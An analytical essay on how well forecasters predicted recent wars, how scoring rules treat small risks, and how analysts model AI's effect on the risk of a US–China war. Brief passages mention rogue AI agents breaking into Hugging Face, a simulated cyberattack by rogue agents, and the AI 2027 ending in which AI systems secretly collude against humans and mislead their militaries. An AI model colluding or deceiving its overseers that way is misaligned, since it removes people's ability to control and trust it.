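Scholars forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fairly well. *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) found that 55.8% of scholars polled by the TRIP project between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022 expected Russia to use force against Ukraine within a year, 20.1% did not, and the rest didn't know. Scholars had done far worse in 2014. According to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?*, only 14% of 905 scholars polled by TRIP between 24 and 27 February of that year expected Russian forces to intervene in Ukraine. Russian forces controlled an airport in Crimea by 28 February.

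Scholars did better at forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than its intervention there in 2014, probably more because the 2022 operation gave more warning than because their judgment had improved. In 2014 Russia moved within days and hid its involvement. In 2022 it needed months to assemble an invasion force, which satellites photographed and American officials described in public. An invasion of Taiwan would probably give similar warning, but a clash between American and Chinese ships might give none.

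Forecasts of what would happen after the invasion were much worse. Within days, Metaculus users gave a 69% chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April and a 71% chance that Russia would take at least three of six large cities by 1 June. Neither happened, so these forecasts score 0.48 and 0.50. On Polymarket, traders gave Volodymyr Zelensky only a 42% chance of still being president on 22 April. These errors are a single mistake, since nearly everyone overestimated the Russian army or underestimated the Ukrainian one. Leading military experts made it too, with great confidence, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*.

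Several commentators were right about either Russia's invasion of Ukraine or Ukraine's resistance, but not both. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrongly concluded that Vladimir Putin would not try. Others foresaw the invasion but expected Ukraine to collapse. Luttwak's mistake is relevant to Taiwan, because a common argument that China is unlikely to invade is that an invasion would be extremely difficult, and this argument only works if China's leaders agree.

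### India and Pakistan, Venezuela and Iran

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, India blamed Pakistan and launched missile and air strikes on 7 May. US intelligence agencies had anticipated this kind of response in their 2023 threat assessment, which judged that India was more likely than in the past to answer a Pakistani provocation with military force. But the assessment gave no probability, and its judgment depended on a provocation whose date nobody could know.

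A numerical forecast's score would also have depended on its threshold. The official death tolls were far below 1,000, so a 2% forecast of an India–Pakistan war would score very well under the usual Metaculus test, while a 2% forecast of a deadly clash would score very badly.

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before the raid, a Polymarket contract on Maduro leaving power by the end of January cost about 7 cents, which implied a 7% chance. If that monthly chance held for a year, it would add up to about 58%, so traders were taking the danger seriously, and they could hardly have known the date of a secret raid. One new account had spent about $30,000 on the contract and made more than $400,000, which led many people to suspect inside information. Polymarket did not pay traders who had bet on an American invasion, because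 it decided that the raid did not count as one.

In February 2026, Sentinel's forecasters put the chance of an American attack on Iran at 38% by 8 March and 66% by the end of March. The first strikes came around the end of February, before both deadlines, so the forecasts have Brier scores of 0.38 and 0.12.

These numbers also show when the team expected an attack. They implied a 45% chance (0.28/0.62) of an attack in the 23 days after 8 March if none had happened by then. If the daily risk was constant over those days, the cumulative chance would have passed 50% around 16 March. That is about two weeks after the attack happened, which is good for an event that depended on one president's decision, but too late for someone who needed to leave Tehran before it.

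None of these attacks was a war between great powers. In Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran, a great power attacked a much weaker state that had no nuclear weapons. Forecasters who predict such attacks well may still misjudge what a government would do if it had to consider nuclear retaliation.

### False alarms

A record that includes only wars would make pessimists look very accurate. Good Authority notes that people who expect military intervention in every crisis would have seemed clairvoyant in the 2014 poll. The table lists five forecasts of attacks or clashes that did not happen.

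| Event | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2026 | 14% (six superforecasters, 2021) | 0.02 |
| Deadly China–India clash before 2024 | 39% (Metaculus, about two years ahead) | 0.15 |
| Deadly US–China clash before 2024 | 8% (Metaculus, about two years ahead) | 0.01 |
| Russian invasion of another country in 2022 | 12% (Metaculus, February 2022) | 0.01 |
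| Invasion, blockade or attack on Taiwan's main island within six months | 1% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025) | 0.0001 |

None of the five events happened, but this doesn't show that the forecasters overestimated the risks. The probabilities add up to 0.74, so even perfectly calibrated forecasters would have expected fewer than one of the events to happen. If the five were independent, the chance that none would happen was about 42%. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will Russia invade any country other than Ukraine in 2022?* (2022) fell as the deadline approached and ended at 1%.

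If even one person had died in the December 2022 fight at Yangtse, the question might have resolved yes, making the 39% forecast look prescient.

A small minority of scholars also wrongly expected China to use force against Taiwan within a year. They made up 10.6% of those who answered the Taiwan question in the same TRIP poll that asked about Ukraine, and 7.2% in March 2022.

### Why good scores do not certify a 2% risk

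Suppose one forecaster thinks the annual risk of great-power war is 1% and another thinks it is 2%. Then a century passes without such a war. The first would have given this outcome a 36.6% chance (0.99^100) and the second 13.3% (0.98^100). The evidence favours the first forecaster by

(0.99/0.98)^100 ≈ 2.8 to 1.

A reader who thought the 1% and 2% annual estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one about a 73% chance of being right. Ten years of peace alone would favor the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 295 years of peace. One war would not show which estimate is right either, because a war in any given year is only twice as likely at 2% as at 1%.

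Researchers could instead test forecasters on many other unlikely events. If someone assigns a 2% probability to each of 1,000 independent events, about 20 should happen if the forecasts are right and about 10 if the real rate is 1%. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large. This test is feasible, but passing it would show only that the forecaster can recognise a 2% risk in general. Great-power war may differ from coups, epidemics and border fights in ways the forecaster does not understand.

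The tournaments did not test this. The Good Judgment Project's questions mostly excluded such low probabilities. In the long-range study, forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and Tetlock and colleagues told them to answer zero if they thought the probability was closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. A forecaster who put the risk of a war at 1% a year would have had to answer zero for the next five years, because the cumulative risk over that period is 4.9%.

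A more direct question is whether people who forecast accurately in the short term hold particular views about long-term dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month debate about such dangers between specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Neither side changed the other's mind much, but a record of accuracy might have shown which side to believe.

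By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the 169 participants' accuracy on them. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, though it still did not beat the rule about trends. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

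These 38 questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, climate technology and AI, but not the outbreak of wars. The sample is also small, and many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which favours a rule that always predicts no change. A relationship may appear after the next group of questions resolves in 2030.

The same check found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI systems, and experts had given 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. People who judge the risk of war well may still misjudge the date of AGI, which matters for any estimate that combines the two.

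Forecasts of nuclear war made in 1997 show how much a score can depend on one event. Proliferation experts gave an average probability of 5% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 10 years, and 11% within 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No country used a nuclear weapon, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with Brier scores of 0.85 for the experts and 0.73 for the others.

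In that study, forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also scored better than those who thought it was fragile. This is only weak evidence that deterrence is robust, because people who believe it is robust give lower probabilities of nuclear war, and lower probabilities score better as long as there is no war.

The experts' forecasts were also more consistent over different periods, though this does not make them correct. Both groups put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at about 40%. The experts' 10-year and 100-year forecasts both imply about 0.5% a year, whereas the other forecasters' answers imply 1.4% a year over the first decade and 0.5% over the century. The other forecasters might have had a reason to think the first decade was especially dangerous, but more likely they did not adjust their answers enough for the length of time.

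Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic rule instead. A forecaster who gave an event probability f scores −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, and lower scores are again better. If a war breaks out, forecasts of 1% and 2% score 4.6 and 3.9, which penalizes the lower forecast much more clearly than the Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.96. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss small risks, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. After a century of peace, the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores would differ by about 1, which is the natural logarithm of the 2.8 to 1 ratio.

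### AI forecasters

Researchers now test AI systems on the same kinds of questions as people. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which regularly gives language models new questions about future events. After adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101. The models had already overtaken the general public. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from late 2025 to early 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap may already have closed.

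It is hard to measure how well a language model predicts wars. Testing it on the invasion of Ukraine is unfair if its training data include news of the invasion, so researchers mostly have to wait for new events. Models trained on similar texts may also make the same mistakes. If ten of them had overestimated the Russian army for the same reason, combining their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

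AI forecasters could be most useful for the test with 1,000 unlikely events. Few people would carefully research that many questions when nearly all will resolve as no, but a model can do so at little cost. Even a model that passed might forecast great-power war poorly, because such a war may not resemble the events in the test.

### Forecasting nuclear escalation

Forecasters have even less experience to draw on when they estimate whether a war would become nuclear. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports its own experiment in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). At three workshops in 2024, a total of 36 experts and skilled forecasters considered crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each workshop used four scenarios set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

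The participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through five steps. The steps were 100 more deaths, which the paper treats as roughly the start of a conventional war, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon outside its own territory, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants could also allow for a crisis that skipped steps. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results gave the overall chance of a nuclear attack on a US state.

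In one of the China scenarios, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of an attack on a US state were twenty orders of magnitude apart. One participant's answers implied a chance of about one in eleven, while another's implied that an attack would practically never happen. Nuclear specialists were not systematically more or less worried than the others. Participants differed so much that the workshops could not show whether a crisis with China was more dangerous than one with Russia or North Korea.

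Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, and someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the uncertainty reflects real disagreement about escalation rather than a fault in the method. That seems mostly right, but the paper also says that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, so a few of the most extreme answers may be mistakes.

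Participants were also more confident than they sounded in discussion, where they stressed how unpredictable escalation would be. On average, their estimates implied a 70–75% chance that, if a crisis ended in an attack on a US state, it would follow the single path each participant considered most likely. They disagreed about which path that was, naming at least five for every scenario.

Such estimates can influence governments. The paper cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022, US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew across the Dnipro river that November before they were encircled, so the forecast was never tested.

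The Carnegie Endowment still sees a use for forecasts of nuclear war, but it wants forecasters to round their estimates to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and to state how uncertain they are. It suggests that future studies use the same scenarios in every workshop, let participants debate their numbers, and ask for probabilities during war games. It also says decision-makers should require intelligence agencies to report the range of individual estimates behind an agreed figure. It wants decision-makers to ask their advisers which path to nuclear war they consider most likely, because advisers who agree on a number may have different reasons for it.

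Publishing the range of forecasts, as proposed, would also help with forecasts of conventional war. Forecasters disagree widely about the probability of a US–China war, for example, but the Metaculus median doesn't show this. Even a published range can be too narrow if most forecasters share a mistaken assumption, as they did about Kyiv.

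## How do analysts model AI's effect on the risk of war?

Analysts have described many ways AI could make a great-power war more or less likely, but have made few numerical estimates of the effect. Some ask forecasters about related events, such as the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Others work out when a government would have reason to attack, run crisis simulations, or multiply a chain of probabilities. The simplest model starts from a forecast of war and assumes that AI multiplies the annual risk by some factor. With a factor of 1.5, the chance of a US–China war over a five-year transition rises from about 8.5% to 12.5%.

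### How AI could raise or lower the risk

A government might start a preventive war because it expects AI to give its rival a lasting lead. Delaney explains this in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* using political scientist James Fearon's 1995 theory. Because war harms both sides, two states should both prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. They may still fail to reach one if each side hides its real strength, or if a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later.

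AI could make it harder for states to judge each other's strength and trust each other's promises. Satellites can photograph fighter jets and data centres, but not the algorithms running inside a data centre. A state with an overwhelming lead in AI could also break its promises without fear of punishment.

A hypothetical example shows how the fear of broken promises can lead to war. Suppose a country values what is in dispute at 100. It has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 from the fighting, win or lose, so going to war is worth 30. If it expects AI to weaken it so much that it would get only 10 from any later deal, it does better by attacking now. If it expects to get 40, it does better by waiting. But if the risk of nuclear retaliation raises its expected losses from the fighting to 45, war is worth only 5, and even the deal worth 10 is better.

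Analysts disagree about how large an advantage AI could give one country over its rivals. Delaney thinks that if only one country developed artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no rival could effectively resist it. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because even superintelligence would struggle to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

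Fearon also doubts that AGI would do much to weaken nuclear deterrence. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND. He points out that a country could not test a plan to destroy all of another's nuclear forces at once. The target could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or even hide small nuclear weapons in the attacker's cities. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its deterrent might still strike first.

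AI could also make a small clash escalate faster. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the common worry about "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. Commanders might also rely on AI recommendations they cannot check.

AI agents could cause an incident that no government intended. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, the Chinese government might not have believed it was an accident.

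AI might reduce the risk of war by improving governments' intelligence about their rivals. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. AGI itself could then help them predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. If it also gave both sides a clearer view of their relative strength, they would reach a deal more easily. Kreps therefore thinks that fast progress could be safer than slow progress, provided governments can observe it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that fast progress is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety.

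Better intelligence could help only to a limited extent. Fearon doubts that AGI could predict whether the United States and China will fight a war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many events that nobody can observe. Governments might also trust a confident AI forecast that was wrong.

Shared fear could also favour peace. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between states. When Root adds dangers that threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intended, cooperation can become worthwhile. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a simpler game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. These models can show which beliefs make conflict more likely,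 but the size of the effect depends on payoffs the modeller must assume.

### Forecasts about AI in nuclear command

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few forecasting studies on AI and US–China conflict. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it with Metaculus, whose professional forecasters made up the panel. Their records put them in the top 2% of Metaculus users.

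The main questions were whether the United States or China would make a neural network, the type of software behind most modern AI, an essential part of its nuclear command systems by January 2028. The network might, for example, plan a missile's path or choose targets. For an event to count, credible public reports had to reveal it by January 2038. The table shows the panel's median forecasts for these and other events before 2028.

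| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Neural network in US nuclear command, publicly known by 2038 | 20% |
| Neural network in Chinese nuclear command, publicly known by 2038 | 15% |
| Chinese military operation in foreign or contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| Air or naval incident between US and Chinese forces, with military casualties | 19% |
| China abandons its promise not to use nuclear weapons first | 5% |
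| Chinese nuclear test | 8% |

The forecasts for neural networks depend heavily on whether the public would find out about their use. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of using one and, if it did, a 35% chance that the public would find out, for a combined forecast of 21%. The same forecaster thought China was more likely to use one, at 70%, but gave it a lower combined forecast of about 11% because the chance of the public finding out was only 15%.

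The 19% forecast of an incident implies about 4% a year, similar to the Metaculus forecast of a deadly US–China clash from around the same time. But the study can't show how much AI contributes to that risk, because none of its forecasts is conditional on another. Multiplying 20% by 19% would give the chance of both a neural network in US nuclear command and an incident only if the two were unrelated, and analysts want to find out whether they are.

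The panel's reasoning is slightly more informative. Some forecasters expected new technology to make an incident less likely, because better tracking would let the two militaries keep further apart. Others noted that replacing crewed aircraft with drones would reduce the risk of casualties. That would lower the forecast without necessarily making clashes rarer, since shooting down a drone would not count. The study predates ChatGPT by two months, so it reflects none of the AI progress since.

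### When would a government attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what would make a government willing to attack to get AGI first or to stop a rival from getting it. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its four main variables:

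- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well the possible ways of preventing that shift would work
- how much they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The risk of war is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country to get AGI will keep its lead. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, because a country that is behind has time to catch up. A government could also make an attack on its AI programme less attractive by spreading the work across many well-protected data centres.

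Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios for how this pressure could lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a country with AGI knows what its AGI can do and may be militarily stronger because of it, while a country without AGI would have to attack a powerful rival on the basis of a prediction.

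If this is right, the standard forecasts may be missing an important path to war. Most discussion of a US–China war starts with a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but if the United States developed AGI first, the more likely preventive attack would be an American one on China's AI programme. That attack would come after the first AGI, so a forecasting question that closed before then would not cover the risk.

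The study's main weakness for forecasting is that "low", like "possible" in the expert surveys, could mean almost any probability. Not every preventive attack would count as a war, either, since even a missile strike on a data centre could kill far fewer than 1,000 people.

Clark thinks the risk of war depends mainly on whether leaders believe that AGI will be extremely powerful. If so, the risk could change quickly without any new technology, for instance after an election or a persuasive intelligence briefing. It would also be hard to estimate from AI benchmarks, which measure what systems can do rather than what leaders believe about them.

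### Simulated crises

Some analysts use simulations, such as RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advise an imaginary US president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of these exercises. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

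This fits the conclusion that beliefs about a first-mover advantage make an attack more likely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the participants may have known the same theory. An "aggressive response" also doesn't necessarily mean war.

A second exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, simulated a meeting of the president's senior security advisers after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants' discussions showed that identifying the source of the attack would be essential to the international response. If two nuclear powers disagreed about who was responsible, the incident could become a crisis between them.

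Exercises can expose a problem that a forecaster might overlook, but they cannot show how likely it is. The designers start with a crisis, so the results don't account for the chance that the crisis never happens. Even the chance of war within the exercise is hard to measure. If three of ten games ended in war, the true rate for games of that kind could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Players may also take more risks than real leaders would, because nobody will die if they make a mistake.

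### Chains of probabilities

Some analysts divide the path to a disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, applies this method to the argument that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to develop superintelligence alone. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeded. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would carry out attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

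Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that the United States gives in, which is not the probability of a US–China war. The same estimates imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

Even Delaney's 17% is not a probability of war, because his definition of an attack includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and the United States could respond by moving its work to better-protected data centres. He also gives no dates, and his estimates apply to the whole period before superintelligence, which could last three years or thirty years.

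Joel McGuire's calculation runs the other way, from war to AI. McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, estimate how much a Chinese invasion of Taiwan adds to the chance that a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For nuclear war, the calculation is

37% × 50% × 5% ≈ 0.9%.

The 37% chance that China will invade within ten years, or about 4.5% a year, comes from about 800 forecasters. McGuire estimated the 50% chance that an invasion would lead to war with the United States and the 5% chance that such a war would become nuclear. He put the chance of an invasion at only 25%, which would lower the result to 0.6%. Forecasters put the chance of American involvement at 62%, which would raise the result to 1.1% if combined with their 37%.

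McGuire's estimate for AI and biological risks rests on weaker evidence, and he introduces it by saying "let's make up some numbers". He starts with a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI or engineered diseases this century. He assumes that 40% of this risk is reducible, that international coordination accounts for 75% of the possible reduction, and that 65% of that share depends on the United States and China working together. About two percentage points of the original 10% therefore depend on their cooperation. He assumes an invasion would cut the prospects for cooperation by a third, which adds about 0.6 points of risk.

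McGuire then adds the two results to get 1.5 points, but they seem to measure different things. The 0.9 points are already discounted for the chance that China never invades. The 0.6 points, as he describes the steps, are the added risk if it does. If that reading is right, the total should be about 1.2 points after multiplying the 0.6 by 37%, or about 3.1 points if an invasion is certain. McGuire's estimates are too rough for the correction to change his conclusion that an invasion would be dangerous, but it matters to anyone reusing the 1.5-point figure.

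McGuire's chain models how war could affect AI, not whether AI makes war more likely. It covers only lost cooperation, but McGuire notes that a war could also push governments to develop AI faster. These possible effects of war on AI make it harder to measure AI's effect on war.

### Multiplying the annual hazard

A risk multiplier is the factor by which AI is assumed to raise or lower the annual hazard. If a multiplier m applies throughout a transition of T years, the chance of war is

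P = 1 − (1 − h)^(m × T),

where h is the annual hazard without the adjustment. With a multiplier of 1.5, five years of transition are as dangerous as 7.5 ordinary years.

The Metaculus forecast for a US–China war implies an annual hazard of about 1.8% and a 91.5% chance of peace over five years. Multiplying the hazard by 1.5 lowers the chance of peace to 0.915^1.5, or about 87.5%, so the chance of war rises from 8.5% to about 12.5%. The table shows the results for other multipliers and for transitions of different lengths.

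| Risk multiplier | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.5% | 20% |
| 1 (no effect) | 3.5% | 8.5% | 16% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23% | 49% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 16% | 30% | 59% |
| 3 | 10% | 23% | 41% | 74% |

The date of AGI matters as much as the multiplier. Doubling the risk for five years produces the same total as leaving it unchanged for ten. Two contributors to the essay collection gave very different timelines. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. With no multiplier, the chance of war over Kreps' 15 to 30 years is roughly 24% to 41%.

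The table is also based on the assumption that AI affects every year of the transition equally. A short period of danger when AGI seems close may be more realistic. If AI triples the hazard for only three years, the chance of war rises from 5% to 15% in a three-year transition, from 16% to 25% in a ten-year transition, and from 36% to about 42% in a 25-year transition. The total risk depends heavily on the length of the transition, but AI adds between six and ten percentage points in all three cases.

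No study provides a multiplier, but a few results can be converted into one. If Burdette and Demelash's "low" probability of preventive war means 1% over five years, added to the existing 8.5% risk, the multiplier is about 1.1. If it means 5%, the multiplier is about 1.6. For Delaney's chain, if one in five of the cases in which the United States does not back down leads to war, and they all fall within the five years, the multiplier is about 1.4. These conversions rely on invented numbers, so they show only that 1.5 is compatible with the studies, not that it is correct.

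The multiplier can also hide very different beliefs. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will have no effect and a 10% chance that it will make war ten times as likely in each of the five years. Averaging the two outcomes gives a 13.6% chance of war, slightly more than if the multiplier were certain to be 1.5. Someone who thinks AI will probably make no difference can still estimate a risk more than 50% above the baseline. Reporting only the average would make this look like confidence in a moderate effect.

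### Counting AI twice

The main problem with multiplying a forecast to account for AI is that the forecasters may already have included AI's effect. Metaculus users also forecast AI progress, so many who answered the question about a US–China war before 2035 had presumably thought about AGI. Multiplying their forecast by 1.5 would then count the added risk from AI twice.

Suppose the crowd's 15% already assumes that AI raises the risk by half during five of the 9.1 years. The nine years are then as dangerous as 11.6 ordinary ones, of which the five years of transition account for 7.5. The chance of war during the transition is

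1 − 0.85^(7.5/11.6) ≈ 10%.

Without AI, the chance of war would have been 6.8%. The average risk of 8.5% already includes some of AI's effect. An analyst who ignores this and multiplies the average again gets 12.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too high, and also wrongly reports 8.5% as the risk without AI.

Conversely, if the forecasters barely considered AI, leaving their forecast unchanged would miss most of its effect. The published median doesn't show how much they considered AI, and this probably varied among them.

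An analyst could avoid the problem by starting with the historical frequency of great-power war, which cannot reflect any effect of AGI. A multiplier of 1.5 raises Clare's five-year figure for a US–China war, assuming a two-fifths share, from 1.9% to about 2.8%. But the historical rate also leaves out the dispute over Taiwan and everything else specific to the present. The choice of baseline changes the result much more than the multiplier does.

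### Separating AI's share with paired questions

A better method is to ask the same people how likely a US–China war is if AGI arrives by a certain date, and how likely it is if AGI does not arrive by then. Weighting the two answers by the chances of AGI and no AGI gives the overall probability of war, as with Metaculus's pair of questions about an American nuclear threat over Taiwan.

Suppose forecasters see a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. They put the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 18% if AGI arrives by 2030 and 12% if it does not. Their overall forecast should be the average, 15%, which matches the one on Metaculus. They associate AGI with 1.5 times the risk of war, and the 15% already includes this difference. If they gave 15% in both cases, they would see no connection between AGI and war.

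The question about a World War III within five years of AGI can't show on its own whether forecasters think AGI makes a world war more likely. That would require a matching question about five years in which AGI has not arrived.

Paired questions are useful only if enough forecasters answer them carefully. If a crowd as small as the one for the nuclear-threat pair gave the same answer to both AGI questions, it would be hard to tell whether the forecasters expected no effect or had not thought about the condition.

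Even careful answers would show a correlation between AGI and war, which may not be an effect of AGI. War might prevent AGI, for example by destroying the factories that make advanced chips. Suppose that AGI has no effect on war and that there is a 10% chance of a war before 2030. Suppose also that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then if there is peace, but only a 10% chance if there is a war. Well-calibrated forecasters would then give war before 2030 a 2% chance if AGI arrives and a 17% chance if it does not. AGI would appear to greatly reduce the risk of war, but the difference would arise only because war makes AGI less likely.

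A common cause can make AGI seem to raise the risk of war even when it has no effect. For example, intense rivalry could lead governments to spend more on AI and also make them more likely to fight. The table gives invented probabilities for two equally likely worlds, and AGI doesn't change the chance of war in either.

| | Chance of AGI | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 70% | 20% |
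| Calmer relations | 30% | 5% |

In a hypothetical case where AGI has no effect on war, the chance of war is still 15.5% if AGI arrives and 9.5% if it does not, because AGI is more likely to arrive in a world of intense rivalry, where war is also more likely. An analyst who divided the first figure by the second would wrongly report that AGI multiplies the risk of war by 1.6.

Better question design can reduce both problems. To stop early wars from distorting the comparison, a question writer could count only wars that begin after the AGI deadline and cancel the questions if a war begins before it. To separate the effect of AGI from that of rivalry, the writer could add a condition about relations between the two countries, such as whether they are holding regular military talks. If that condition perfectly distinguished the two worlds in the table, the apparent effect of AGI would disappear.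 But with two yes-or-no conditions, the writer would need four questions, and at most one would be scored, so forecasters would have little reason to research the other three.

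## What do AGI scenarios and strategy papers imply?

The best-known AGI scenarios and strategy papers describe how a war could start much more often than they estimate how likely one is. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence in which the United States and China come close to fighting several times, but its main text gives no probability of war. Readers can draw some conclusions about risk from such texts once they work out what kind of claim each one makes.

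### Stories, warnings, conditional claims and forecasts

A forecast gives a probability for a defined event by a stated date, like Metaculus' 15% for a US–China war before 2035.

A modal story describes, step by step, the course of events its writers consider most likely, but it doesn't show how likely they think the alternatives are.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) of a "real chance" that the final stage of the AI race would take place during a world war. He expected AGI around 2027 and noted that many people also expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. "Real chance" is at least as hard to convert into a number as "serious possibility," which Sherman Kent's colleagues took to mean anything from 20% to 80%. It also leaves open whether AI would cause the war or just arrive at the same time.

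*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly warns that destabilising AI developments could "raise the odds of great-power conflict", but its abstract doesn't give the current odds or the size of the possible increase. That phrase could describe an increase from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 21%.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario, thinks that if America were on track to get superintelligence three months before China, China might consider something dramatic, such as strikes on American data centres. Because this claim is conditional, getting a probability of war from it requires estimates of how likely that situation is, how likely China would then be to attack, and how likely an attack would be to lead to war.

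### The wars that do not happen in *AI 2027*

The story contains at least five moments at which a war could plausibly begin:

- In mid-2026, Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to end the West's advantage in chips.
- In February 2027, China steals an advanced American model. The US president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese AI company, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.
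- In August, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan.
- In October, American officials consider sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably require military strikes, but this seems extreme and unlikely to them.
- In 2028, in one of the story's two endings, AI systems on each side convince their own military that the other is building terrifying new weapons.

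The United States and China do not go to war in either ending, but that doesn't mean Kokotajlo and colleagues consider war unlikely. They wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Suppose they thought each of the five moments had a 5% chance of leading to war. Peace would be by far the most likely outcome each time, so they would never write a war into the story. Yet the chance of at least one war would be 23% (1 − 0.95^5). With 14 such moments, it would be just over 50%.

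The reason for peace matters too. In the ending where the race continues, peace holds because the two countries' most advanced AI systems secretly agree to support each other against humans. That outcome is not evidence that nuclear deterrence would keep the peace.

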